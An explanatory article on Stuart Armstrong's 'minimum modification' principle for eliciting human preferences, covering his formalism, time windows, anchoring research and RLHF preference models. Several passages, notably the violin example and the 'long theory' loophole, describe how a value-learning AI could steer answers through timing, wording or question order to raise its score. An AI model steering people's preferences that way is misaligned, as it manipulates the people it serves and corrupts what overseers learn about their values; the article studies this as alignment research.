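# Eliciting human preferences with minimum modification of the person

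## What minimum modification asks and why it was proposed

Preference elicitation, long used by economists and pollsters, means finding out what people want by presenting them with questions or situations and noting how they react. It matters for AI safety because many researchers hope to build AI systems that learn their goals from people, and a system that learns by prompting people can change what they want. Minimum modification is the principle that such a system should change the person, and the person's judgement, as little as possible while eliciting their preferences. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed it while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

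Minimum modification is meant to avoid creating a preference by asking about it. For example, a system might ask a woman whether a tribe of Neanderthals, discovered alive today, should have human rights. She has never thought about it and says yes more or less at random. Later a friend brings the subject up, and she defends her answer with reasons she has found since, because she would like to be consistent. If the system then checks its record against her opinion, the record looks accurate, even though she had no opinion on Neanderthals until the system asked. A commenter writing as Avturchin raised this possibility under Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* and recalled psychological research that demonstrated such behaviour, but didn't name any.

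### Why a learner has to ask, and when it acts

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want instead of having its goal written by hand. The goal is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes, and designers build the system to maximize that number. A reward function for a cleaning robot might give one point for every clean room and subtract ten for every broken vase. If the designers didn't think to include the household's cat, the robot would lose no points for frightening it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called it very challenging to code values directly into a machine and examined the alternative, in which an agent learns them interactively from programmers, other people or its surroundings. He found that the agent's current values can conflict with the ones it will have after learning more,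 which can give it a motive to manipulate the learning.

Stuart Armstrong thought that watching people was not enough to learn their preferences, although it might seem safer than asking them questions. He explained why in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Someone who means to lose weight but eats cake every afternoon may prefer cake to being thin, or may prefer being thin and choose badly, and the behaviour is the same in both cases. Armstrong had co-written a paper proving the general result that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is, or infer its rationality without assuming something about its preferences.

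He got around the proof by assuming that preferences are in people's mental models. Someone going to the cinema, for example, might picture the evening with and without a friend, and judge it better with the friend. That judgement is a partial preference, which means the person ranks one situation above another within a small model of the world, with everything else the same. It doesn't provide a general rule for what the person would want in other circumstances.

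Very few of these models are active at any one time. Armstrong noted that while he wrote his post, he was thinking about how to explain himself to the reader and not about his political beliefs or his taste in music, though a question would have brought them to mind at once. So a learner that wants more than a handful of partial preferences has to prompt the person. Anything that gets a person to picture a situation and judge it counts as an intervention here, even if the person doesn't reply. It could be a friend's question, an email or a television report in the background.

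The risk of prompting depends on when the system acts on what it has learned. In offline learning, people answer the questions, designers freeze the resulting reward function, and the system then acts on it. An online learner acts on its current estimate of the reward function while new answers keep revising that estimate, much as a news feed adjusts to each click while it chooses the next item. The motive that Armstrong described in 2015 arises most directly in online learning, because the same system asks the question and collects the reward that the answer defines. Freezing the reward function removes the motive only if whatever picks the questions gains nothing from how the later phase goes. A planner that chooses this month's questions to raise next month's score has the same motive as an online learner, even if its designers call the process offline.

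### The principle and its three restrictions

Armstrong stated the principle in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, which had appeared by 28 January 2019, when he published a worked example. He wanted the person's reaction to be "as close as possible to an unvarnished initial reaction", and he worried about giving an AI system too much power to change people's values when its job was to reflect them. Under the principle, the intervention has to be short, fall in a short time window, and be the first in that window.

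Short interventions offer some protection because one question or one email leaves little room for argument, flattery or repetition, but how much depends on who is asking. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) pointed out that almost everyone accepts a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and almost everyone objects to brainwashing. He asked what happens when such a conversation is brainwashing. No human can currently overwhelm most others in ten minutes, but a far more capable AI system might, and a time limit that works well for human interviewers would then be much too generous.

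Armstrong suggested a time window of something like a week. He thought a single moment was too narrow because people are often in no state to reflect, although he considered instinctive reactions informative as well. By the end of a long window, the person may have changed for reasons of their own, and their reaction no longer reflects the moment the elicitor cares about. A short window also has a drawback, which Armstrong acknowledged in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, a post of June 2019. Suppose someone wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, out of boredom with apples, but believes today that they will still want apples tomorrow. If asked today which fruit they will want tomorrow, they will sincerely give the wrong answer, even though nobody has influenced them. Armstrong called this a known problem with his method and a strong practical argument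 for assessing preferences over time. However, more assessments mean more contact with the person, which makes it harder to keep modification to a minimum.

Being first in the window matters because an earlier intervention could influence the person's reaction to a later one. A system that may ask ten questions in a row can use the first nine to steer the answer to the tenth. But only one intervention per window can be first, so if the learner needs a thousand first reactions from the same week, at least 999 of them never happen. Armstrong accepted this and described the full set of reactions as a highly idealised object that an AI system should estimate, since no one could test a person on so many interventions.

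This was also his answer to the Neanderthal case. He replied to Avturchin that the woman's later rationalising hardly mattered, because nobody was thinking of carrying out all these interventions. That reply works as long as the system only estimates what she would have said. It doesn't help an elicitor who actually asks her and then has to deal with a random answer and everything she builds on it. It also leaves open whether her imagined first answer would have been very informative. Armstrong addressed that question in a note he added to the post. He expected questions like this one partly to reveal hidden preferences and partly to force a choice that could have gone differently. He expected the answers to contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions was informative too.

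Armstrong thought it very valuable to ask people new questions, even though avoiding them would disturb people least. He used the term "one-step hypothetical" for a short question about a situation new to the person, asked without lengthy description or argument. He had in mind philosophical thought experiments that the person hadn't met before, or ideas that cut across their usual political boundaries. He compared this to the very first step of coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal under which an AI system would follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A one-step hypothetical instead asks only what the person, as they are now, would make of a new problem. This is a small departure from the person's current state, but as far as one can tell from the Neanderthal example, it is also the kind of question most likely to create a preference. The principle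 is therefore hardest to follow where Armstrong thought elicitation most useful.

He wrote that there may be ways to reduce the AI's influence other than the three restrictions, but that the initial reactions remain useful. A designer who finds a better safeguard can therefore relax a restriction without giving up its aim.

### Measurement effects and steering

The principle addresses two problems that are easy to confuse. The measurement effect is a change in the person or the answer caused by being asked, whatever the asker's aims. Steering is influence on the answer that the asker has an incentive to exert because the answer affects the asker's score.

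*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, January 2019) shows how a neutral asker can cause a measurement effect. Armstrong imagines a person putting a price on a small violin. In theory, the system has the person's answers to unlimited hypothetical questions, asked at different times and in different words. The made-up prices scatter widely around a mean of about 5.5, and they vary with the time of day (morning, midday or evening) and with whether the violin is described, accurately, as "handmade". In practice, the system could ask only one or perhaps two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further data. Thinking about the violin is enough to cause this change, even though the system has no interest in a high or low price.

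Suppose the system also buys presents for this person, and its score for each present is the value the person puts on it minus its price. The violin costs 4. If the system asks at a random hour in plain words, it can expect a valuation near 5.5 and so a score near 1.5. Evening valuations run higher than average in Armstrong's data, so suppose that an evening question which mentions the handiwork brings a valuation of 8. The score is then 4, for the same violin and the same person. A system built to raise its score therefore has a reason to wait until evening and use the warmer wording, and it can do both without saying anything false. A system with no stake in the answer might also ask in the evening, but it would have no reason to prefer that time.

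If designers cut the link between the answer and the score, the reason to steer disappears, but the person's attitude to the violin still shifts after the first question or two. The three restrictions limit how far any asker can move a person, but they let the asker choose which short question comes first, at what hour and in what words. The violin example suggests that this freedom alone can change an answer considerably. Armstrong's idealised version avoids the problem because the system would consider every phrasing at every hour, so nobody would choose among them.

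A commenter on the violin post, tailcalled, asked whether the original answer might be more suspect than the later ones, since people usually suppose their opinions become more valid the longer they think about a subject. This is a fair objection. Minimum modification needs a baseline against which to measure change, and Armstrong chose the initial reaction. Someone who chose the considered opinion instead would see much of the measurement effect as improvement.

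### What the first reactions were for

Armstrong explains his reasons for that choice more clearly in the research agenda he published on 17 June 2019. He aimed to combine one person's many partial preferences, taken at about one moment, into a single utility function, which here serves as a reward function and scores whole ways the world could go. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he divided the project into two parts. The first identifies people's internal models and the partial preferences in them. The second combines those partial preferences into an overall preference, respecting as far as possible what he calls meta-preferences, which are the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish to be more generous. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a response by another researcher, describes the second part as sorting partial preferences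 into levels and then aggregating them from the top level down, with the procedure itself open to revision after each level.

One-step hypotheticals belong to the first part, where they are used to select which partial preferences to include. Armstrong warned in the agenda that asking a question can create partial preferences where none existed, and that longer interaction can create more extreme ones. Mistakes at this stage would be hard to undo. He wanted a utility function largely because it would remain stable once the system had it, and that stability would also preserve any preference that a question had accidentally created.

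Armstrong described human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, and thought the first three relatively easy to handle. The agenda deals with change by choosing a single moment, and with manipulation by keeping the AI system from influencing the learning. It mostly handles contradictory preferences by weighting them and adding them up. He had no comparable fix for underdefined preferences. His example was an elected leader who starts to do authoritarian things, so that citizens cannot tell whether to resist a tyrant or put up with a bad government until the next election. If they have never considered such a case, he said, they don't have a preference about it. Minimum modification can then keep the asker's contribution small, but there is no earlier preference for it to protect. Armstrong later returned to this kind of difficulty in his work on concept extrapolation,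 the study of how to carry a concept into situations where its old definition fails. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several.

*Models of preferences in distant situations*, which Armstrong published in March 2019, objects to letting a person develop for a while and then using the preferences they end up with, because those preferences depend on the route. A person who becomes poor through medical bankruptcy may want different things from one who became poor through alcoholism or a dubious investment, and an AI system could make someone poor in still other ways. Armstrong was also wary of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has revised their preferences until these agree with one another and with their meta-preferences. Very simple preferences reach that state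 most easily, so a push towards it risks discarding things that people value. These are good reasons to distrust an end point that the system can choose, but they don't show that a first reaction is right. Armstrong claimed only that first reactions were useful material.

### The alternatives and the order of decisions

Other approaches can replace or complement minimum modification. An elicitor can use people's reflected judgement as the standard, asking what they conclude after they have had information and time to think. A system with a good enough model of the person can predict their reaction without asking. Designers can choose a learning rule that gives the system nothing to gain from shifting the answer, as Armstrong tried to do in 2015 with an agent that is "indifferent" to how its learning turns out. They can also train the respondent to give steadier answers and notice attempts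 at influence, though this deliberately modifies the person.

An elicitor applying the principle must first decide whose reactions count, at which moment and within what window, because otherwise there is nothing to measure change against. The elicitor then estimates how asking would affect this person on this subject even if the asker were perfectly neutral. That estimate helps determine how much to explain beforehand and whether to ask at all or predict the reaction instead. Before the first real question, the elicitor also has to find out what the system stands to gain from one answer over another, and remove or reduce that gain. If the system will keep learning while people use it, its influence needs a limit during that period too. Finally, the elicitor should plan a test for influence before anyone answers, because afterwards there may be no uninfluenced person left to compare with.

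## Defining which reactions count

An elicitor who wants to stay close to a person's first reaction has to say which reaction that is. This is hard because the same person would react in thousands of different ways to different prompts over a single week. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong formally described a reaction as a mental model plus a judgement within it, and then collected all the reactions that short interventions would produce.

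### Worlds, models and judgements

The construction starts with $W$, the set of all possible worlds. Each world is a complete universe with its whole history, so nobody can hold one in mind. People instead think with a model $M$, which has a limited number of variables. Armstrong called these variables properties, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on, and gave each property $P_i$ a domain $D_i$, the set of values it can take. If the property is whether it is raining, the domain is yes and no.

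Most thoughts leave most properties open, so Armstrong worked with sets of states. A basic set of states $S$ restricts each property to a subset $S_i$ of its domain. Where $S_i$ is the whole domain, the thought leaves that property unconstrained. Some thoughts, such as "Exactly one of my two sisters is coming", can't be expressed as a basic set, because what the thought allows for one sister depends on what the other does. Armstrong therefore let a general set of states be a union of basic ones. In this example, the union combines the set where only the elder sister comes with the set where only the younger comes.

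A grounding map $g$ connects thoughts to the world. It takes a set of states $S$ to $g(S) \subset W$, the set of all worlds that fit the thought. The thought about the sisters corresponds to every possible world in which exactly one of them turns up, regardless of what else happens there. Finding $g$ for a real person is the old problem of symbol grounding, or how a symbol comes to stand for a thing. Armstrong proposed an empirical test, in which a mental variable stands for a feature of the world if knowing the variable helps to predict the feature. But he recognized that a researcher who may define mental variables in any complicated way can make one of them correlate with almost anything.

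The last piece is the judgement $J$, a function that takes two sets of states and gives a real number. The sign of $J(S, S')$ shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly, although Armstrong admitted that strength is difficult to define. $J$ is anti-symmetric, meaning $J(S, S') = -J(S', S)$, so if $J(\text{tea}, \text{coffee})$ is 1, then $J(\text{coffee}, \text{tea})$ is -1. It is also partial, with no value for most pairs. It must be non-trivial for at least one pair, since otherwise the person hasn't judged anything.

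Armstrong's worked example is gossip about four friends, A, X, Y and Z. For each of the six possible pairs, a yes/no property records whether the two are sleeping together. Each pair also has two onlookers, and for each onlooker another property records whether they believe the pair are sleeping together, believe they aren't, or don't know. That adds twelve properties with three values each. Armstrong didn't give the total number of states, but multiplying his figures gives $2^6 \times 3^{12} = 34{,}012{,}224$, for a model that covers only which of the four friends are sleeping together and what the others believe about it.

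Now suppose somebody reports that X is sleeping with Y, but that A hasn't realised this and wrongly thinks Y is sleeping with Z. The report constrains four of the eighteen properties:

- $P_{XY} = 1$: X and Y are sleeping together.
- $P_{YZ} = 0$: Y and Z are not.
- $P_{XYA}$ is either "don't know" or "not sleeping together".
- $P_{YZA}$ is "sleeping together".

These constraints leave one state in eighteen, or 1,889,568 by the same arithmetic, which form the set $S_G$. Let $S'_G$ be the same set except that A correctly believes Y and Z are not sleeping together. Armstrong suggested that a person who values honesty might judge $J(S_G, S'_G) = -1$, meaning that it is worse if A believes something false about Y and Z. That person would be comparing two sets of nearly 1.9 million states each by considering a single variable.

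### Holding other things constant

In making the judgement about A's mistake, the person was comparing worlds that match in all other respects. The judgement doesn't mean that every world in $S_G$ is worse than every world in $S'_G$, since a world where A is mistaken and everyone is healthy is surely better than one where A is right and there is a plague. Armstrong spelled this out in *Partial preferences and models*, where he divided the variables into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background. A partial preference then consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, such that for every background $z$ the world with $y^+$ and $z$ is better than the world with $y^-$ and $z$.

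His example was deciding whether to walk or run home. Sweden's GDP, the number of deaths from malaria and Voyager 2's distance from Earth are all background to that decision, and the person can be badly wrong about them without harm. But these figures are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, because someone who learned that Voyager 2 was about to land on their head would certainly run. Each partial preference therefore depends on unstated expectations about the background, and an elicitor who applies it where those expectations fail is no longer using a judgment the person made.

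Armstrong ended the post by wondering whether others had already worked out his idea, and to some extent they had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*, logicians have extensively studied *ceteris paribus* preference, the preference for A over B with all else equal. This kind of preference is also the basis of CP-nets, a compact way for AI systems to represent preferences.

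Armstrong later replaced this definition because two fixed foreground values can express "I would rather have a chocolate ice cream than a kick in the groin", but not "$n+1$ people is better than $n$ people", which ranks a whole series of worlds. He first tried a preorder, a kind of ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs uncompared, which covered every case but also let in far too many other structures. In *Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited*, he settled on a one-to-one map $l$ that makes one particular change to a world, such as removing one person. The preference is then that each world $x$ in a certain set is better than $l(x)$. Applying the map repeatedly gives a chain of worlds, each worse than the one before. For the ice cream and the kick, every chain has two worlds. For population, a chain that starts from an idyllic village covers perhaps thousands of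 people, while one that starts from a civilisation spread across the stars is vastly longer. The preference for more people therefore implies nothing about a village of $10^{20}$ inhabitants, because no such village exists on any chain.

All of these definitions assume that there is a mental model to find. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the context of a partial preference as "supposedly" the model the person was using. The qualifier is fair because an elicitor sees only the person's answer. A commenter on the original post doubted that anything in the human mind is a preference. On this view, people act in patterns and observers treat the patterns as things. Armstrong called it a normative assumption to identify preferences with judgements inside models, meaning that researchers choose to do so and the universe doesn't force them to. This choice gets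 round his proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, but it leaves elicitors able to check only whether they have found the judgements the definition refers to, not whether those judgements match some deeper set of true preferences.

### From interventions to reactions

So far the formalism describes a single reaction, which is a pair $(M, J)$. Let $\mathcal{M}_J$ be the set of all such pairs, and let $H_t$ be the set of interventions that could happen to the person at time $t$. Armstrong's central object is a map

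$$f : H_t \to \mathcal{M}_J$$

which assigns to each possible intervention the model and judgement it would bring about. The map is counterfactual: almost none of these interventions will ever take place, and $f$ gives what would happen if they did.

Because $f$ gives a model and a judgement, the person's reply is not part of the reaction. If someone tells a colleague that they love the new office but privately pictures the old one and judges it better, their reaction favours the old office. The reply is only evidence of the reaction, and in this case it is poor evidence.

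Armstrong borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, to explain why a prompt can bring out something that was already there. Translators know a great deal that they can't get at by introspection, but they can draw on it when given words and sentences like those they trained on. Similarly, a question about music brings out preferences that a person already had while thinking about work. The comparison is most convincing for subjects the person has practice in.

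An intervention includes its exact wording, its timing and the identity of whoever makes it. Rephrasing a question can bring up a different model of the same issue, or a different judgement within the same model. Experiments on wording suggest how much answers can change. Armstrong wanted $f$ to contain all of these contradictions, so that the later synthesis could weigh them against one another.

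To include reactions from more than one moment, he extended the map to a window of length $T$. The set $H_t^T$ contains the short interventions that could happen at any time from $t$ to $t+T$, provided that no other intervention comes earlier in the window. Even a single question, asked in ten wordings at each of the 168 hours in a week, gives 1,680 entries. Each entry assumes a separate version of the week in which the person has heard none of the others, so a system has to predict nearly all of these reactions without asking.

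### How long the window should be

Armstrong's suggested window of about a week is a compromise between two errors. A very short window overfits to momentary urges, treating them as features of the person. Someone questioned ten minutes before lunch, for example, will put a high value on food. A longer window gives more time for someone to manipulate the person's preferences, or for those preferences to drift on their own. A person who starts a new job in March may think differently about working hours by June, and a three-month window would mix the two views. Armstrong described the same trade-off for a variant in which the designers average a person's utility function over a period.

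Armstrong made two remarks about short-term stability that seem to conflict. He justified widening the window beyond a single moment by saying that preferences rarely change in so short a time, but elsewhere he wrote that they do change over short periods, without people feeling that they have become someone else. Both can be true if a person's lasting dispositions stay the same while their reactions fluctuate around them. The window should then be long enough to cover the fluctuations but too short for the dispositions to change. The right length will depend on the subject, and Armstrong didn't explain how to find it.

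Choosing a window also doesn't determine how much weight each reaction in it should get. In the violin example, prices from a whole day fell into morning, midday and evening groups. Armstrong pointed out that an elicitor could give extra weight to the evening prices because there were fewer of them, or try to work out which of the three selves best represented the person. An elicitor who used a window of one morning would avoid this decision, but only by leaving out the midday and evening selves without noticing.

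A week may be too long for some people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. If this is true of even a minority of users, their tastes could change completely within a seven-day window, and their reactions on the last day would come from people the recommender had helped to change.

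The window limits what counts as the person's preference at time $t$, but evidence about that preference can come from outside the window. Armstrong noted that, with a good theory of how preferences change, a preference from one time can be evidence of what someone would have preferred at another. A diary from last year might help an elicitor estimate how its writer would react this week. But if she has since changed her mind, the diary is evidence of her old view, and her reaction this week is what counts.

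### Why each intervention comes first

MacIver (2014) described a problem with Dutch book arguments that helps explain why only first reactions count. These arguments aim to show that someone's preferences are incoherent by constructing a series of deals that would be certain to lose them money. But they switch between preferences at an instant and offers made over time. The person can update between offers, and the offers themselves provide new information.

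The same thing can happen in an ordinary interview. Suppose an elicitor asks a woman whether she would rather go on holiday to Lisbon or Oslo, then Oslo or Crete, then Crete or Lisbon. She picks Lisbon, Oslo and Crete, which makes a circle. Her preferences may really contradict one another, or the second question may have got her thinking about beaches, so that by the third she wanted something different from a holiday. The transcript is the same in both cases. If each answer had been the first reaction in its own version of the week, the earlier questions couldn't have caused the circle. Armstrong wanted the synthesis to keep and weigh genuine contradictions but exclude changes caused by the questioning, and the definition separates the two by requiring each reaction to be the first.

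The requirement is most sensibly read as letting the person's ordinary week carry on, with the question as the first thing the elicitor adds to it. Taken literally, it would be almost impossible to meet, because any email or television report that prompts a judgement would count as an intervention, and a person goes through dozens of those on the first morning of the window. The sensible reading works for a researcher who telephones a stranger, but less well for a company whose system both asks users about their preferences and chooses what they watch, because every item in the feed is then an intervention by the same elicitor. To meet the requirement, the company would have to leave its users alone from the start of the window until it asked the question, or else measure change from before the feed could influence them.

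### Questions people have met before and questions they haven't

Armstrong used the term "zero-step hypotheticals" for more usual questions, which the person can answer at once, such as whether they like jazz. A one-step hypothetical moves a short way from the person's experience. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is a one-step question because people can picture the situation without a lengthy description that might sway them. It also shouldn't put them in an unusual state of mind. The number of steps roughly measures how far the question takes the person from where they started.

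Formal work suggests that even one step can change a preference. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out that most models of rational action take all possible states and actions as given in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. In their own model, preferences can also change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light. Someone who hears for the first time that a tribe of Neanderthals might need rights has met such a possibility. On this account, her reaction is an updated preference, and she had no complete earlier version for the question to reveal. The model's update rules keep the change as small as possible, much as Armstrong wanted, but they also preserve consistency, whereas Armstrong's $f$ lets inconsistent reactions stand.

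This bears on Avturchin's objection about invented answers. Formally, Armstrong was right to set aside the person's later defence of an invented answer, because $f$ includes only the first reaction. The random answer is harder to deal with, because $f$ assigns exactly one reaction to each intervention, and a person who would effectively toss a coin has no single reaction. A probability for each possible reaction would describe her better.

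The full map offers a way to distinguish an invented answer from a hidden preference. If the woman would say yes to Neanderthal rights at nearly every hour of the week and in nearly every neutral wording, she has a stable disposition, whether or not she knew about it. An elicitor learns very little from a single yes if small changes of hour or wording would flip her answer. Armstrong expected most cases to lie in between, with contradictions that follow a pattern. An elicitor who has asked only once can't see the pattern, and would need to estimate the neighbouring reactions before giving the answer much weight.

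### Simple and composite partial preferences

A short question can produce a long train of thought. Armstrong's example comes from the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. If ten firefighters could go in and save it, but with a 10% chance that all ten would die, should they go?

One person's immediate reaction might be that no mere object is worth a human life. Another's might be that the relic is worth even ten lives because millions have worshipped it. Armstrong called these simple partial preferences, since each consists of one model and one comparison. His own answer was much longer. He doubted that the relic was genuine but valued it as an important medieval object. He noticed that he didn't much miss the historical objects lost by earlier generations, and warned himself about status quo bias, the tendency to favour things as they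 are. He considered the millions who might enjoy the relic in future, and the religious and French people who wouldn't want to lose it. He treated a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, and took into account that firefighters accept such risks and are probably young. He guessed that the relic wasn't worth the risk, but thought he would change his mind if the risk were lower or the object more valuable.

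Armstrong marked seven partial preferences and four meta-preferences in this reasoning. He called the result composite, and he didn't count the final "no" as a partial preference of its own because it doesn't exist within any single model.

Whether a reaction is simple or composite therefore depends on the person as much as on the question. Two people can both answer no to the relic question, one because of a rule about human life and the other because of an estimate, which would have led to a yes if the staircase had been slightly safer. The elicitor would record the same answer for both. Asking each of them why would reveal the difference, but a follow-up question isn't first in its window, and it may lead the person with the simple reaction to construct reasons they didn't have.

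Counting a composite verdict as one more partial preference can also make the final utility function wrong. Suppose someone judges A better than B and B better than C, each with strength 1. When Armstrong simply added such judgements together, A came out one unit above C. Adding a separate judgement that A is better than C doubled the gap to 2, although the first two judgements already implied it. He later used a method that fits one utility function to all the comparisons at once, treating the strength of each as the target difference in utility between the two options. With this method, the first two judgements alone put A two units above C, and adding the third, also of strength 1, reduces the gap to about 1.33. So if the person worked out the third answer from the other two, counting it distorts the result under both methods, in opposite directions.

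### Situations far from experience

Even a very short question can be about a situation far from anything a person knows. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals included questions about heaven and hell and about what to do if plants were conscious. He counted people's reactions to these questions but gave them less weight.

His main reason was that concepts depend on associations that hold in everyday life. A plant is ordinarily green, rooted and unaware of being eaten. A conscious plant might no longer be the kind of thing that the person's feelings about plants refer to. People also get facts wrong about unfamiliar situations. For instance, they imagine that reaching a goal will bring lasting satisfaction, when they would soon get used to it. And because there are few reliable reactions to extreme cases, the assumptions built into the learner influence the result more than the person does.

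*Models of preferences in distant situations* examines what a one-step hypothetical question measures. A well-off person asked what they would do if they were poor may say that they would save, but if they really became poor, they might think it better to spend. They may also answer that they would have their personal accountant draw up the best plan for poor people, an answer Armstrong dismissed because it rests on a false picture of poverty. The hypothetical question records the person's present opinion in favour of saving. If the system acted on that opinion after the person lost their money, it would hold them to a view they had come to resent. The judgement they would make once poor is not a safe substitute, because a system that can influence how they become poor can also influence that judgement. Armstrong didn't choose between the present opinion and the later judgement. He expected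 a good synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome with either, but he was stating a requirement for the synthesis, which gives no reason to believe that it will be met.

*By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* proposes that the synthesis should mark down morally ambiguous worlds unless the person's other preferences favour them. Armstrong acknowledged that this adds an explicit status quo bias, but thought it justified because he preferred prudence to recklessness in defining someone's values. He was concerned about moral ambiguity rather than distance itself, so a world with spaceships and today's morality raises no particular difficulty. Harder cases include a world where people have voluntarily become slaves and one populated by computer copies of people that are similar but not identical to the originals.

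One difficulty with the lower weight is that the elicitor decides what is extreme. A devout woman may have thought about heaven and hell every day since childhood, so for her the question is zero-step and her answer is among her most settled. Armstrong recognised that people can feel entirely certain about extreme cases, and he kept that certainty separate from the penalty, which the synthesis imposes from outside. But if unfamiliarity is the reason for the penalty, the elicitor should judge it person by person, because a fixed list of strange topics would also lower the weight of preferences held by people for whom those topics are part of ordinary life.

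### Preferences that reverse, and preferences with conditions

The commenter who doubted that anything in the human mind is a preference also questioned whether human preferences are anti-symmetric. A person might prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange to the apple tomorrow. Armstrong's anti-symmetry condition seems to rule this out, because $J$ can't favour each fruit over the other.

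Strictly speaking, the reversal doesn't violate the condition, which applies to a single judgement. $f$ can assign one judgement to a question on Monday and the opposite one on Tuesday. Armstrong gave a different answer, calling the reversal an example of a conditional preference. The person may want an orange if they have eaten apples all week. Once the model includes a variable for the week's fruit, the Monday and Tuesday judgements concern different situations and no longer conflict. Economists can do the same for a man who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. He looks consistent once bread with butter and bread without it count as different options.

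The commenter agreed that adding conditions was an improvement, but still worried that an AI system built on the formalism might overlook other variables, since the missing one had been easy to overlook in a very simple example. Armstrong called this a valid point. Conditions can also be used too freely. If every preference may depend on the entire history of the universe, no two reactions can contradict each other, but for the same reason no reaction gives any information about another. A condition is useful to an elicitor only if it will come up again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the problems that even proponents of the preference-based approach acknowledge, so the difficulty is not peculiar to Armstrong's formalism.

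*Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* suggests that a meta-preference could solve part of the problem even at a single moment. A person who wants to be free to follow different tastes at different times has, in effect, already endorsed preferring an orange tomorrow. One commenter thought the wish to follow one's own unexplained whims was very common and very strong, and hadn't seen anyone model it well.

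Conditional preferences also create a loophole in minimum modification. Suppose the system asks someone, "If a long theory convinced you, would you want to believe it?" The question is short, and it can be the first in its window. Many people would say yes, since doing so sounds like a promise to be open-minded. But a system that takes the answer at face value may then present a long theory and adopt whatever values the person ends up with. Armstrong recognised that such a preference would in practice remove the restrictions, because a yes to one permissible question would allow all the lengthy persuasion they are meant to prevent.

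Armstrong responded by accepting a conditional preference only if a short stream of data, unlikely to manipulate the person, is enough to meet its condition. "I want to eat something different from what I've eaten this week" passes easily, since a list of a few meals is enough. The preference about long theories fails. Among the preferences that pass, he wanted to give more weight to those that fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be, and less to those that look ad hoc. He expected machine learning to make that assessment.

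He also suggested that the preference about long theories might cancel itself out, because many theories can sound convincing. This would help if the person heard all of them on equal terms. But a system that chose which theory to present first could prevent the cancellation by choosing one that included arguments against the others. The limit on data is better protection, though it is incomplete, since a sufficiently capable system might need only a short argument.

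The limit also excludes some sincere wishes. A student who says she would like to read moral philosophy for a year and then live by whatever she concludes is expressing a considered wish about her own values, but the rule discards it because a year of reading is a long stream of data. Armstrong accepted a narrower picture of her values to keep the system's influence small. An elicitor unwilling to make that trade-off could also consider who can bring the condition about. If the student chooses her own books, the system gains little from her wish, but if the system draws up the reading list, it can also choose her conclusions.

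## What asking does to the person and the answer

An elicitor can't undo actually asking a question, so whatever the question changes stays changed. Some of the changes experimenters have measured affect only the person's immediate answer, others affect what the person does afterwards, and a few affect what the person thinks days or weeks later. An elicitor can discard a distorted answer or ask somebody else, but can't easily restore a person's earlier attitude.

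### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price. For each of six products, the students said whether they would pay that price and then named the most they would pay, knowing that some of these offers could lead to real purchases. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. A starting number that pulls later estimates towards itself is called an anchor.

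The anchor changed how much the students said things were worth, but mostly didn't change how they ranked them. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In Armstrong's notation, the anchor changed the size of the judgement $J$ but not its sign. This is a problem for his synthesis, which uses the sizes as weights when preferences conflict.

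The strength of anchoring in any particular case is harder to predict. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect. So a number in the question will probably affect the answer, but it may not triple it. The keyboard experiment also doesn't show whether the effect outlasted the session. A student who offered $56 might have gone home with a new idea of what keyboards are worth, or might soon have forgotten the number.

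### Shaping the answers on purpose

Most researchers treat effects like these as errors to avoid, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) produced them deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems, people compare pairs of options and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. To do this, the algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people's choices follow from what they value. If people choose in some other way, the algorithm learns the wrong reward function. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the model the algorithm already assumed.

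Their participants watched a delivery van move around a grid. The van loses 1 point for each ordinary move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose it starts five moves from the destination and two paths each take three moves. Path A picks up a coin but leaves the van six moves away, while path B collects nothing and leaves it two moves away. Path A has the higher score so far, at -2 against -3. But if there are no more coins on the way, the van can finish with at most 42 points after path A and 45 after path B.

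A preference model based on partial return assumes that people compare the scores so far, so it predicts they will choose A. A model based on regret assumes that people compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Path A falls short by 3 points and B by none, so this model predicts they will choose B.

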